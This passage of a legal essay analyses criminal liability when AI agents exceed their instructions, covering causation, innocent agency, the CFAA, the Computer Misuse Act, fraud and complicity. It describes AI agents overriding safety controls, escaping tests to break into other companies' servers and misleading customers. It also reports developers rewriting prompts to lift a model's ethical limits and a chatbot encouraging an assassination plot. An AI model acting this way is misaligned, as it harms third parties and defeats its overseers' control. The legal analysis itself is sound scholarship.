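In *Empress Car* (1998), the House of Lords considered what counts as abnormal. A company kept diesel in a tank near a river. It had fitted a pipe that bypassed the wall meant to contain spills, and the tap had no lock. An unidentified person opened the tap, and the diesel ran into the river. The Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. Lord Hoffmann distinguished between ordinary events, which do not break the chain of causation, and extraordinary ones, which do. Vandalism and leaking pipes are ordinary, even if a particular company could not have foreseen them. A terrorist attack might be extraordinary.

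On this approach, a surprising strategy can still be an ordinary kind of event. An AI agent may bypass a control by a method no engineer has seen before, but AI agents often bypass controls. What counts as ordinary also changes with experience. A few years ago, a court might have found it extraordinary for an AI agent to leave a test and break into another company's servers. That would be difficult to argue after the disclosures of July 2026.

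*Empress Car* has limited authority, however. It concerned a pollution offence that requires no proof of fault, and the Lords said in *Kennedy* that it did not set a general rule for criminal law. They were worried that courts had used it to hold drug suppliers responsible for other people's free choices. That worry does not arise when an AI agent intervenes, because no person has made the choice. *Empress Car* also left open whether the company had itself opened the tap, since the Lords only had to decide whether it had caused diesel to enter the river. That question matters for crimes defined by an act, because a prosecutor has to show that the defendant did the act.

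American courts that follow the Model Penal Code would reach much the same result in DEATH using a different test. When an offence requires recklessness, the actual result must either fall within the risk the defendant was aware of or involve the same kind of harm and not be too remote or accidental. The managers knew about the overrides, and a burst vessel is the obvious danger.

### The Crumbley prosecutions

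Some American courts go further than *Kennedy* and hold people responsible even when someone else deliberately commits a crime. In November 2021, 15-year-old Ethan Crumbley shot and killed four students at his high school in Oxford, Michigan. His parents, James and Jennifer, had bought him the gun a few days earlier. On the morning of the shooting, the school had called them in about a violent drawing he had made, but they did not take him home or tell the staff about the gun.

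The parents argued that they could not be guilty of manslaughter because their son had chosen to kill. In March 2023, the Michigan Court of Appeals allowed the prosecution to go ahead. On factual causation, the court found that the murders would not have happened if the parents had not bought the gun, or if they had taken their son home (Michigan Public, 2023). On legal causation, it held that the son's decision would not break the chain of causation if it was reasonably foreseeable, and that there was enough evidence that it was.

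The parents had separate trials in 2024. Each jury convicted on four counts of involuntary manslaughter, and each parent received a sentence of 10 to 15 years in prison, according to Court TV's *Judge upholds James and Jennifer Crumbley’s convictions*.

These convictions make it harder to argue that an AI agent's decision breaks the chain of causation. Ethan Crumbley pleaded guilty to murder as an adult, so the law treated him as fully responsible for his choice. If such a choice need not break the chain, the decision of a system that cannot be responsible for anything should be even less likely to break it. The evidence also resembles that in DEATH, since the parents and the managers both had specific warnings and a simple way to prevent the harm.

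The comparison has limits. Parents have a legal duty to take reasonable care to control their children, and no court has established a similar duty for AI developers. The ruling on causation also came before the trials. Fortune (2023) points out that prosecutors needed only probable cause at that stage, a low threshold, and a jury's verdict does not bind other courts. In England, *Kennedy* would make it harder to convict on the same reasoning.

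Other Michigan cases have had the opposite outcome. When the victims' families sued the school's staff, the state's Court of Appeals emphasised that the teenager had "made the definite and premeditated decision" to bring the gun (Michigan Public, 2024). The staff had legal immunity unless their gross negligence was the most direct cause of the harm, a stricter test than the one for manslaughter. In another prosecution, a judge dismissed the case against the mother of a teenage driver who killed an 18-year-old, and the victim's mother appealed (Maxwell, 2026, *Grosse Pointe mother appeals dismissal of involuntary manslaughter case*).

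The Crumbleys have also challenged their convictions. Bridge Michigan reported that in June 2025 the trial judge found prosecutors had wilfully failed to disclose agreements with two important witnesses, but thought setting aside the convictions would be too severe. This dispute has no bearing on causation. Both parents then took their cases to the Court of Appeals, according to ArcaMax. In July 2025, Michigan's Supreme Court refused to release Jennifer Crumbley in the meantime, according to Michigan Public's *MI Supreme Court denies Jennifer Crumbley release request* (2025).

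### Innocent agency

Causation is enough to connect a person with a result, such as a death. For crimes defined by an act, a prosecutor may need the doctrine of innocent agency, under which someone who commits a crime through an innocent agent is the principal offender. The innocent agent may be a young child, someone the offender has deceived, or someone who is not responsible because of mental illness. If a doctor hands a nurse a syringe of poison and says it is medicine, the law treats the nurse's injection as the doctor's own act.

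The innocent agent doctrine looks promising for AI agents, which also act without guilt. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code holds people accountable for conduct that they cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in, provided they have the kind of fault that the offence requires. Both requirements create problems for a prosecutor when an AI agent exceeds its instructions.

An AI agent is not a person under the code. The International Criminal Court's statute has a similar limitation, since it covers people who commit a crime "through another person". Courts generally refuse to stretch the wording of criminal statutes against a defendant, so a prosecutor could lose on this point alone.

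Other versions of the doctrine avoid the problem. Section 2(b) of title 18 of the US Code punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if they did it themselves, and does not require the act to be another person's. In England, judges created innocent agency, so they could in principle extend it to AI agents without waiting for Parliament. Legislatures elsewhere could solve the problem by adding a few words to a statute.

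The requirement of fault is a much more serious obstacle. Suppose a woman asks a six-year-old to fetch her umbrella from a stand, and the child brings back a stranger's more expensive one. The child is an innocent agent, but the woman is not a thief, because she did not intend to take anyone else's umbrella. Suppose instead she knew the child often picks whichever umbrella looks nicest. She may have been careless or even reckless, but theft requires dishonesty and an intention to keep the property from its owner, and the child's innocence cannot substitute for either.

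Innocent agency makes a person liable for an act done through an agent only if that person had the fault the offence requires. If a laboratory's staff wanted to steal data and sent an AI agent to do it, the doctrine would make them principal offenders. If they only knew that the agent might exceed its instructions and steal data, it would make them guilty only of offences for which recklessness is enough. Most of those are offences of causing a result, for which a prosecutor can rely on ordinary causation instead.

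### *R v Michael*

*R v Michael* (1840) might seem to extend the innocent agent doctrine to agents that exceed their instructions. Catherine Michael wanted to kill her baby, who was living with a nurse, so she gave the nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. While the nurse was out, her five-year-old son gave the baby a large dose, and the baby died. The judges upheld Michael's conviction for murder, treating the poisoning as if she had done it herself.

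Michael had not planned for the boy to be involved and did not know what he was doing. But the baby died of the poison, as she intended, and only the way it was given differed from her plan. Her case therefore does not show that people are responsible for whatever their innocent agents do, however unexpected.

*Michael* would therefore help a prosecutor if a user told an AI agent to break into a particular company by guessing passwords and the agent got in through a software flaw instead. It would also help if the agent delegated the work to other agents the user knew nothing about, as the nurse's son took over without Michael's knowledge. It does not help when the user never wanted a break-in, as in BREAK-IN, where the staff intended the AI agent to attack their own practice targets. *Michael* would be a case of overreach only if Michael had sent real medicine and the boy had found poison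 himself.

### People who work for an AI agent

AI agents can also have innocent people working for them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an AI agent with access to a credit card can hire people for physical tasks through online job platforms. One site, RentAHuman, exists for this purpose. Someone hired to deliver a parcel may not know that it contains stolen goods.

Krook argues that a worker's liability probably depends on what the worker knows. In one of his scenarios, a user gives an AI agent a lawful goal, but the agent exceeds its instructions and commits a crime. The worker who delivers a parcel is innocent, the AI agent cannot have a guilty mind and the user did not want a crime, so none of them has the fault that the doctrine of innocent agency requires. Krook proposes new offences, including strict liability for users and workers where a risk is common knowledge.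 These offences would fill the gap, but unless the legislature defined "common knowledge" narrowly, they would risk convicting a courier who had no reason to suspect anything.

The analysis changes if the worker knows the facts. Suppose the AI agent in DEATH had paid a technician to disable a relief valve, and the technician understood that this would probably kill someone. The technician would be guilty as a principal offender. In England, the managers could then use *Kennedy* to argue that the technician's free, deliberate and informed act had broken the chain of causation. This would be their best argument, and the AI agent's own decision would hardly matter to it.

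### The AI agent as a tool

A prosecutor can avoid the word "person" by treating the AI agent as a tool. Convicting someone who shoots a victim doesn't require the doctrine of innocent agency, because using a gun is the shooter's own act. The same is true of software. US courts convicted Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across the internet in 1988.

A person can commit an assault through a device even when he is elsewhere. In *DPP v K* (1990), a schoolboy hid acid in a hand dryer, intending to come back and wash it out. Another pupil switched on the dryer, and it blew acid into his face. The English court compared this with setting a trap and held that the boy had assaulted the next user just as if he had switched on the machine himself. A later court rejected the definition of recklessness used in the case, but not its treatment of the dryer. On this reasoning, someone who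 recklessly releases a robot that hits people could be guilty of assault, because recklessness is enough for that offence.

Some writers object that an AI agent is no longer a mere tool. Krook calls it an actor, because it plans and makes decisions on its user's behalf. Mukherjee and Chang think it is neither a simple tool nor a person. They point out that Roman law had an intermediate category for slaves, who were property but could do business for their masters. A master was liable for the whole of a transaction he had ordered, but if he had only given the slave a fund to manage, he was generally liable only up to the fund's value. This compromise worked for debts, because a court can order someone to pay part of a sum. It is less useful in a criminal trial, where the defendant is either guilty or not guilty of each charge.

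The prosecution must prove fault whether the AI agent is treated as a tool or as an innocent agent, so the choice between them matters less than it may seem. Gabriel Hallevy treats an AI system as an innocent agent when a programmer or user deliberately uses it to commit an offence. He does not think this model suits cases where the system decides to commit the offence based on its own experience, and he offers a separate model for crimes that are a natural and probable consequence of using the system.

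Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use an AI system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent. That pursuit could be good evidence against a user who chose the goal. If an AI agent spends a week trying to empty a stranger's bank account, its user may well have told it to. The evidence is much weaker when the agent exceeds its instructions, because the user chose only the task and the agent chose the forbidden means.

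### The chain in each test case

In DEATH, causation should not prevent a conviction. The vessel would probably not have burst if the managers had not put the AI agent into service. The agent is not a responsible person whose choice could break the chain of causation, and its override was not an extraordinary event, because the managers had already seen it do the same in trials. If a tired operator had also missed an alarm that night, the managers would probably still be a cause of the death, because another person's carelessness seldom breaks the chain.

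If a separate company had developed the agent, the managers' decision to use it despite knowing about the overrides might protect that company from liability. But the managers did not choose for anyone to die, so it is uncertain whether a court would treat their decision as a free and informed act that broke the chain of causation.

In FRAUD, a court could easily treat the AI agent's messages as the firm's own statements, because the firm chose to speak to its customers through the agent. Whether the court called the agent a tool or an innocent agent would make little difference. But an element of the offence is missing because no human being was dishonest. Once a manager reads the false messages and keeps the agent selling because the sales are good, the manager is knowingly using it to deceive people. Treating the agent as a tool or an innocent agent can then connect the manager's dishonesty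 with each new false statement.

BREAK-IN is the hardest of the three. The staff caused the intrusion in the ordinary sense, but causing an intrusion may not amount to the crime of unauthorised access. Treating the agent as a tool might make its entry the staff's own act, but it would not make the entry intentional. If the staff had noticed the agent inside the other company's servers and told it to copy the data, they would have intended the copying.

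## Offences that require intent: computer intrusion and fraud

The managers in DEATH can be guilty of homicide even though they didn't want anyone to die. BREAK-IN and FRAUD are harder to prosecute because the main offences of computer intrusion and fraud require that a person intended the intrusion or acted dishonestly.

*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and head of information security at the software company Ivanti, who compares the recent incidents to a tiger whose owner has left the cage unlocked. The owner may not want the tiger to do anything bad, but is responsible for not locking it in. Nelson's view is largely consistent with homicide law if the tiger kills a neighbour. If the tiger instead enters the neighbour's house and eats their food, the owner has been just as reckless and may have to pay for the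 damage, but has not committed burglary, because burglary requires intent.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. The offence that best fits BREAK-IN is in section 1030(a)(2)(C) of title 18 of the US Code. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, either without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtained information. A basic violation carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the information is worth more than $5,000.

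Two of these elements are easy to establish. Almost every computer connected to the internet is a protected computer, because the term includes any computer that affects interstate commerce. The laboratory also obtained information when its AI agent copied the data.

It can be harder to decide whether access was authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant looked up a licence plate in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper purpose, because he was entitled to use the database for his work. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, later held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorisation. Nobody therefore commits the crime of unauthorised access when an AI agent reads public web pages,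 even if it does so against its instructions. The agent in BREAK-IN, however, entered another company's private servers without anyone's authorisation.

In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) argues that someone who logs in with another person's password is authorised only while acting on that person's behalf. Kerr compares this to an employee who has the key to the boss's house to feed the pets. If a customer gives an AI agent a bank password to pay a bill, and the agent uses it to search the bank's systems for weaknesses, that access would probably be unauthorised under Kerr's test, though the customer never intended the search.

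Intent is the main obstacle. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the Justice Department tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Anthropic's staff did not know that their test environment was connected to the internet, so they could hardly have known those facts. The staff in BREAK-IN knew more, but when they launched the last run they knew only that an intrusion might happen.

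### Reckless damage after an intentional entry

The act has a separate group of offences for people who damage computers, and one of them mentions recklessness.

| Provision | What the defendant must do | Fault required for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command that causes damage | Intent |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and so cause damage | Recklessness |
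| Section 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and so cause damage and loss | None |

Cohen and colleagues base a theory of liability on section 1030(a)(5)(B), arguing that a company could be reckless if it disables the safeguards on a highly capable model, tells it to exploit software weaknesses and leaves it some route to the internet. Michael Zweiback, who used to lead a federal cybercrime unit in Los Angeles, also thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its AI agents recklessly. He says that if an escaped agent did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

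Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the intrusions. He also thinks it would be hard to attribute an AI agent's intentions to them. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, would not consider a charge under the act as it stands.

Raj and Bailey have the better argument, because the recklessness in section 1030(a)(5)(B) concerns only the damage. Suppose a hacker breaks into a hospital's network to read a celebrity's medical records, knowing that the intrusion might crash the system, and it does. The hacker intended to get in and was reckless about the crash, which is what the provision covers. The staff in BREAK-IN may have been reckless about both the entry and its consequences, but they didn't intend the entry.

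The theory has another weakness in BREAK-IN. The act defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. The AI agent only copied data, so the company it copied from still had everything it had before. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the agent had deleted files, changed settings or left its own code running on the servers.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's incidents. He said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. The substitution shows how closely the AI agents' behaviour matches the conduct element of the offence, but it also adds the missing fault element, since an employee who did the same things would have intended to do them.

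### Intent in launching the AI agent

The offence requires intentional access, so a prosecutor could not establish the required intent in BREAK-IN merely by arguing that the staff launched the AI agent on purpose. People can intend an act without intending what follows from it. For example, someone who fires a rifle at a target on a shooting range intends to fire, but does not intend to hit a car parked behind the range.

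The staff intended the AI agent to break into the laboratory's own practice computers, which the laboratory had permission to attack. A court would therefore have no criminal intent to transfer to the computers the agent actually entered. In *Latimer*, where a belt meant for one man hit someone else, the English court could transfer intent because Latimer was already trying to commit a crime against the man he swung at.

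Intent can also be conditional. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a carjacker's accomplice testified that the plan was to steal cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used his gun if a driver had given him a hard time. The Supreme Court held that a willingness to kill if necessary could satisfy the carjacking statute's requirement of intent to kill. By analogy, a user who tells an AI agent to get a rival's price list, and to break in if it can't find the list any other way, conditionally intends a break-in. In BREAK-IN, the instruction to attack only the practice targets is evidence against such an intent.

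Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that when a user gives a broad goal to an AI agent known to be good at hacking, courts might ask whether unauthorised access was foreseeable enough for the user's decision to count as knowing participation. It adds that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could strengthen the case against an operator even when nobody authorised the intrusion. Such evidence could help to prove that a user's claim of surprise was false. But if the user really was surprised, foreseeability shows only that the user should have been more careful.

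Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in cybersecurity, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident can say it did not know what its AI agents could do. After several incidents, in Kajunju's view, another one is at least "knowing". This argument is persuasive if a laboratory restarts the same agent in the same environment a day after the agent broke into someone's servers, but much less so if the laboratory has since rebuilt the environment. Even if the laboratory acted knowingly, the offence requires intentional access. When Congress changed the act's wording from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, a Senate report explained that the access had to be the person's conscious objective. A laboratory that expects an intrusion but would much rather avoid it does not have that objective.

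### The Morris worm

*United States v. Morris* (1991) is the closest precedent for software that did more than its maker wanted. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security without attracting attention. To keep the program from overloading a computer, he had it check for an existing copy first. But an administrator could have blocked it by faking the answer, so he set it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and computers at universities and military sites around the country crashed.

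Morris argued that the prosecution had to prove he intended both to access the computers and to cause the damage. The appeal court disagreed and upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Cohen and colleagues cite the case in support of a prosecution over AI agents. The case helps with the conduct element, because the court treated the program's entry into each computer as access by Morris, although he had not chosen the individual computers and gave the program no further directions. A laboratory therefore could not defend itself merely by saying that nobody was operating the agent at the time.

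The case does not help with intent. Morris designed his program to guess passwords and exploit software flaws so that it could get into computers where he had no account. Only the damage was an accident, although Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes him as having accidentally created an internet virus. In BREAK-IN, the entry itself was accidental. *Morris* would be a much better precedent if the staff had built their AI agent to break into outside companies' servers and look around quietly, and it had unexpectedly crashed the servers.

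A civil case that Cohen and colleagues cite has the same limitation. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner sued after a remote software update unintentionally damaged his car's system. The court held that he had adequately alleged intent. But Porsche had deliberately sent the update to its customers' cars, so it had chosen to reach the computers that were damaged.

Techdirt also says that the AI agents in the July incidents followed their instructions, which were to achieve a goal by any means necessary. If a laboratory gave those instructions to an agent it knew could reach the internet, the case would be closer to *Morris*. But OpenAI's instructions were narrower, and Anthropic's staff did not know that their models could reach the internet.

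### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided the first major appeal about AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit set the order aside.

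The judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. According to Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court did not have to answer. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court held that the word means a person, including a company, and that the assistant is only a tool. Because the user's browser communicated with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did so directly, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

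The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals just for using an AI browser. The case was civil, but the same words define the crime, so the reasoning also applies to prosecutions. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10.

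Perplexity's defence would not work for the laboratory in BREAK-IN, because no customer was involved and the AI agent ran on the laboratory's own computers. If the agent is a tool, the laboratory was using it. The decision therefore removes one possible defence, that the agent and not its operator accessed the other company's servers, but it does not establish intent.

The ruling may leave no one guilty when a customer's AI agent breaks into a computer system. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a cheap flight, and the agent breaks into an airline's booking system from the customer's laptop. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the customer might be the person who accessed the system, but the customer intended only to get a ticket. The developer might have known the danger but would not have accessed anything. Neither would be guilty under section 1030(a)(2), even though the developer could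 have prevented the intrusion.

The judges tried to keep their decision narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They also rejected Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law, which they said concerns "the person accessing or causing the access". Those words would fit BREAK-IN better than the federal act does, because the staff undoubtedly caused the access. But the California offence requires the defendant to act knowingly, so recklessness would still not be enough.

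### The Computer Misuse Act and reckless release

In the United Kingdom, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure unauthorised access to a program or data. The defendant must know at the time that the intended access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years.

The conduct element is much easier to prove than in the United States. Starting a test causes a computer to perform a function, even if the computer belongs to the laboratory and the AI agent never gets out. A prosecutor therefore does not have to prove that the agent's entry was the staff's own act. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so someone who releases a program to break into whatever it can find is guilty.

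But the staff in BREAK-IN intended the AI agent to access only the practice targets, and they knew this access was authorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) similarly finds no apparent intent to secure unauthorised access in the real case.

An English prosecutor might have more success if the laboratory had been practically certain of an intrusion. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, the House of Lords allowed juries to find intent where a defendant knew that death or serious injury was virtually certain. If courts took the same approach to computer misuse, knowing of a one-in-ten risk of a break-in would not be enough, but a laboratory could be guilty if it launched a test that it knew would end in a break-in, even if it regretted the result.

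Section 3 of the act covers people who impair the operation of a computer, and recklessness about the impairment is sufficient. As in the American provision, however, recklessness is not sufficient for every element. The defendant must do or cause an unauthorised act and know at the time that it is unauthorised. Parliament therefore provided for a hacker who crashes a system unintentionally, but not for a laboratory that did not intend its AI agent to hack anything.

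Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to release, recklessly or negligently, a system that can cause harm in cyberspace. A recklessness offence would fit BREAK-IN well, and a laboratory that took sensible precautions would have a defence. A negligence offence could also criminalise a tester who misconfigured a network connection without noticing. Civil damages seem more proportionate for that kind of mistake unless somebody is badly hurt.

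*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) similarly points out that US hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

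### Fraud without a dishonest person

Fraud raises a similar problem that is easier to solve. A court can treat the AI agent's false messages as the firm's own statements, but the prosecutor still has to find a person who was dishonest.

Mondaq gives the example of a struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to bill the US government, telling it to maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent starts using false billing codes that increase the payments. Health care fraud requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully", and nobody at the hospital has done so. Mondaq argues that the staff were, at worst, negligent in failing to notice.

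That conclusion depends on what the staff had seen. If the hospital's finance director noticed that income had jumped without an increase in patients and chose not to ask why, a prosecutor could argue wilful blindness. The government could also bring a civil claim under the False Claims Act, which treats reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge and allows triple damages.

In federal fraud cases, some American courts, including the Ninth Circuit, have treated people who make statements with reckless indifference to the truth as if they knew the statements were false. A prosecutor could use this against the managers in FRAUD if they had read the developer's tests and put the AI agent in charge of sales anyway. The managers would reply that they had made no statements themselves and had told the agent to obey the law. The prosecutor would still have to prove that they meant to cheat the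 customers. Their indifference to the truth, if they profited from it, would be evidence of that intent, but not conclusive proof.

In England, the Fraud Act 2006 covers a person who dishonestly makes a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The person must know that the representation "is, or might be," untrue or misleading. This makes it easier to prosecute managers who know that their AI sales agent sometimes gives customers false information, since they know that its statements might be untrue. They also intend the firm to gain from the sales.

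A jury would then decide whether the managers were dishonest. Under *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), it would first establish what they actually knew or believed, and then judge their conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. Managers who thought a new version of the AI agent had stopped lying would probably be careless but honest. A jury would be much less likely to accept that they were honest if they knew the agent was still misleading customers and kept the money because nobody had complained. FRAUD is therefore easier to prosecute in England than BREAK-IN, if the prosecutor can prove what the managers knew.

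### Prompts as proof of intent in China

A Chinese case shows how written instructions to an AI system can help to prove intent. In 2023, two developers created AlienChat, a companion chatbot based on foreign AI models. It had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid. A Shanghai court convicted the developers of producing obscene material for profit. The court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to a year and a half.

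According to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, the court relied on a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, in which 3,618 chats (about 29%) contained obscene material. This is evidence of what the chatbot produced and does not show what its developers wanted.

The court treated the wording of the system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, as proof of intent. The developers had rewritten them to get round the model's ethical restrictions. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that one phrase allowed explicit sexual content and another allowed the chatbot to be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law".

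The defence argues that the developers wanted livelier and more emotional conversations, not pornography. It also says that the foreign models tended to produce sexual content anyway and that users encouraged it. On appeal, the defence asked for experiments to test whether the same prompts would always produce pornographic content. The results would help show how much the prompts contributed, but they would not settle what the developers wanted, since a person can ask a model for something and not get it every time. The appeal hearing began on January 14, 2026, and the court adjourned it to obtain expert opinions.

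If the Shanghai court read the prompts correctly, the chatbot produced what its developers had asked for and so did not exceed its instructions. In BREAK-IN, the laboratory also removed restrictions, but it did so to measure the AI agent's abilities, and it told the agent to stay inside the test. The laboratory's prompts would be evidence for the defence, unless other records showed that the staff had never expected or wanted the agent to obey them.

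### What prosecutors have said and done

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs the US attorney general to prioritise cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. Cohen and colleagues explain that this includes using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for later use in a crime. But the order applies only to people who have broken the existing law, and a president cannot remove the requirement of intent from a statute. The order therefore makes prosecution more likely where a human ordered the intrusion, but changes little in BREAK-IN.

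In September, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau needed to pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", but should not punish people who lawfully create something that a criminal then changes and spreads. His remarks cover misuse, but not a laboratory that lawfully creates an AI agent and loses control of it. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said only that the Justice Department will investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. As of September 24, according to Tucker, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation of the autonomous attacks.

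Prosecutors' decisions may also depend on who the defendant is. Techdirt quotes the news site TechCrunch as suggesting that the Justice Department might be more eager to charge a Chinese developer than an American one, and might find a case easier if an AI agent had attacked critical infrastructure. Greater damage could justify putting more resources into a case, but it would not show that anyone intended the access.

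The states have their own computer crime laws. On November 18, 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that she declined to name the other companies or the banks. She announced no charges.

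Arizona may be able to secure a conviction more easily than the federal government if the AI agents disrupted the banks' services. Its computer tampering statute covers a person who, acting without authority, recklessly disrupts computer services or causes their disruption. A prosecutor could argue that a developer caused the disruption by running an AI agent that it knew might escape. The developer would answer that it had full authority to run a test on its own computers, and the court would have to decide whether "without authority" refers to launching the agent or to what the agent did inside the banks' systems. This clause would not apply if the agents only looked at or copied data, and the clause on access requires the defendant to have acted knowingly.

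## Complicity

Complicity is guilt for a crime that someone else commits, based on having helped or encouraged it. If one man drives another to a bank and waits outside while the other robs it, both are guilty of robbery, the robber as the principal offender and the driver as an accomplice. The doctrine seems to fit BREAK-IN and FRAUD, where people gave an AI agent the task and the tools, and the agent did the forbidden act.

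A prosecutor must prove that a principal offender committed a crime, and that the accomplice helped or encouraged it with the required state of mind. A small amount of either is enough. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), an English case Krook cites, the court considered a husband who hears that someone is going to kill his wife and replies "oh goody", which would be enough encouragement.

Much more depends on the accomplice's state of mind. According to Just Security, US law generally requires an accomplice to act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and knowing about it is not enough. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) gives the example of *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria ran a telephone answering service in California and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. He gave them no special advantages and had no stake in their trade, so the court held that his help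 was not criminal.

English law is stricter with suppliers. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator knew a lorry was overloaded but let the driver take it onto the road. The court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding the driver's offence. Mr Justice Devlin said that someone who knowingly sells a gun for a murder can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the money.

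Under English law, an accomplice must know roughly what crime is planned. In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), a man bought cutting equipment that thieves later used to break into a bank. The court upheld his conviction, but said he had to know what type of crime the thieves were planning, not just that they were planning something illegal. A developer that knows only that some of its millions of users are criminals knows even less than someone who knows that a particular person is planning something illegal.

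### Why an AI agent cannot be the principal offender

In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor signalled to his driver that it was safe to reverse, and the bus hit two pedestrians. The magistrates acquitted the driver of careless driving because he had relied on the signal. The conductor therefore could not be guilty of helping him drive carelessly, even though the accident was mostly the conductor's fault.

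When an AI agent exceeds its instructions on its own and enters a server, its operators are not accomplices, because the agent cannot commit an offence for them to help with. An operator could be an accomplice only if another operator committed the crime, either personally or through an innocent agent.

This differs from a case where a principal offender escapes punishment. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Report 22*, which proposed new rules for Washington, would let a court convict an accomplice even after acquitting the supposed principal offender. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that someone had committed the offence.

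A legislature could treat an AI agent as a principal offender for the purposes of complicity. The staff in BREAK-IN would still not be guilty as accomplices, because they did not intend to help with an intrusion into another company.

An AI system cannot be an accomplice either. Krook discusses the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he was an assassin. The chatbot replied, "I'm impressed." When he later said that he meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II, it assured him that he could. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle. Krook thinks a human who had sent the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accomplice. The judge accepted that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot or its maker was to blame.

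### Natural and probable consequences

Human criminals also exceed their accomplices' instructions, and courts have had to decide when the accomplices are responsible. Under the natural and probable consequences doctrine in US law, someone who intentionally helps with one crime is also guilty of a further crime that a reasonable person would have foreseen as a result of it, even if the accomplice did not foresee it.

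In *People v. Luparello* (1986), Luparello, a California man, wanted to find his former lover. He asked some friends to get the information from an acquaintance of hers "at any cost", and they shot the acquaintance dead. The court upheld Luparello's murder conviction, although he had wanted information from the man and had no reason to want him dead.

A user who tells an AI agent to reach a goal by any means necessary acts rather like Luparello. But the doctrine has always had critics, because it lets courts convict people of serious intentional crimes for what may be only negligence. The Model Penal Code omits it. In 2014 California's Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using it to prove premeditated murder, and in 2018 the state's legislature abolished it for all murder. Federal courts and a number of states still use it.

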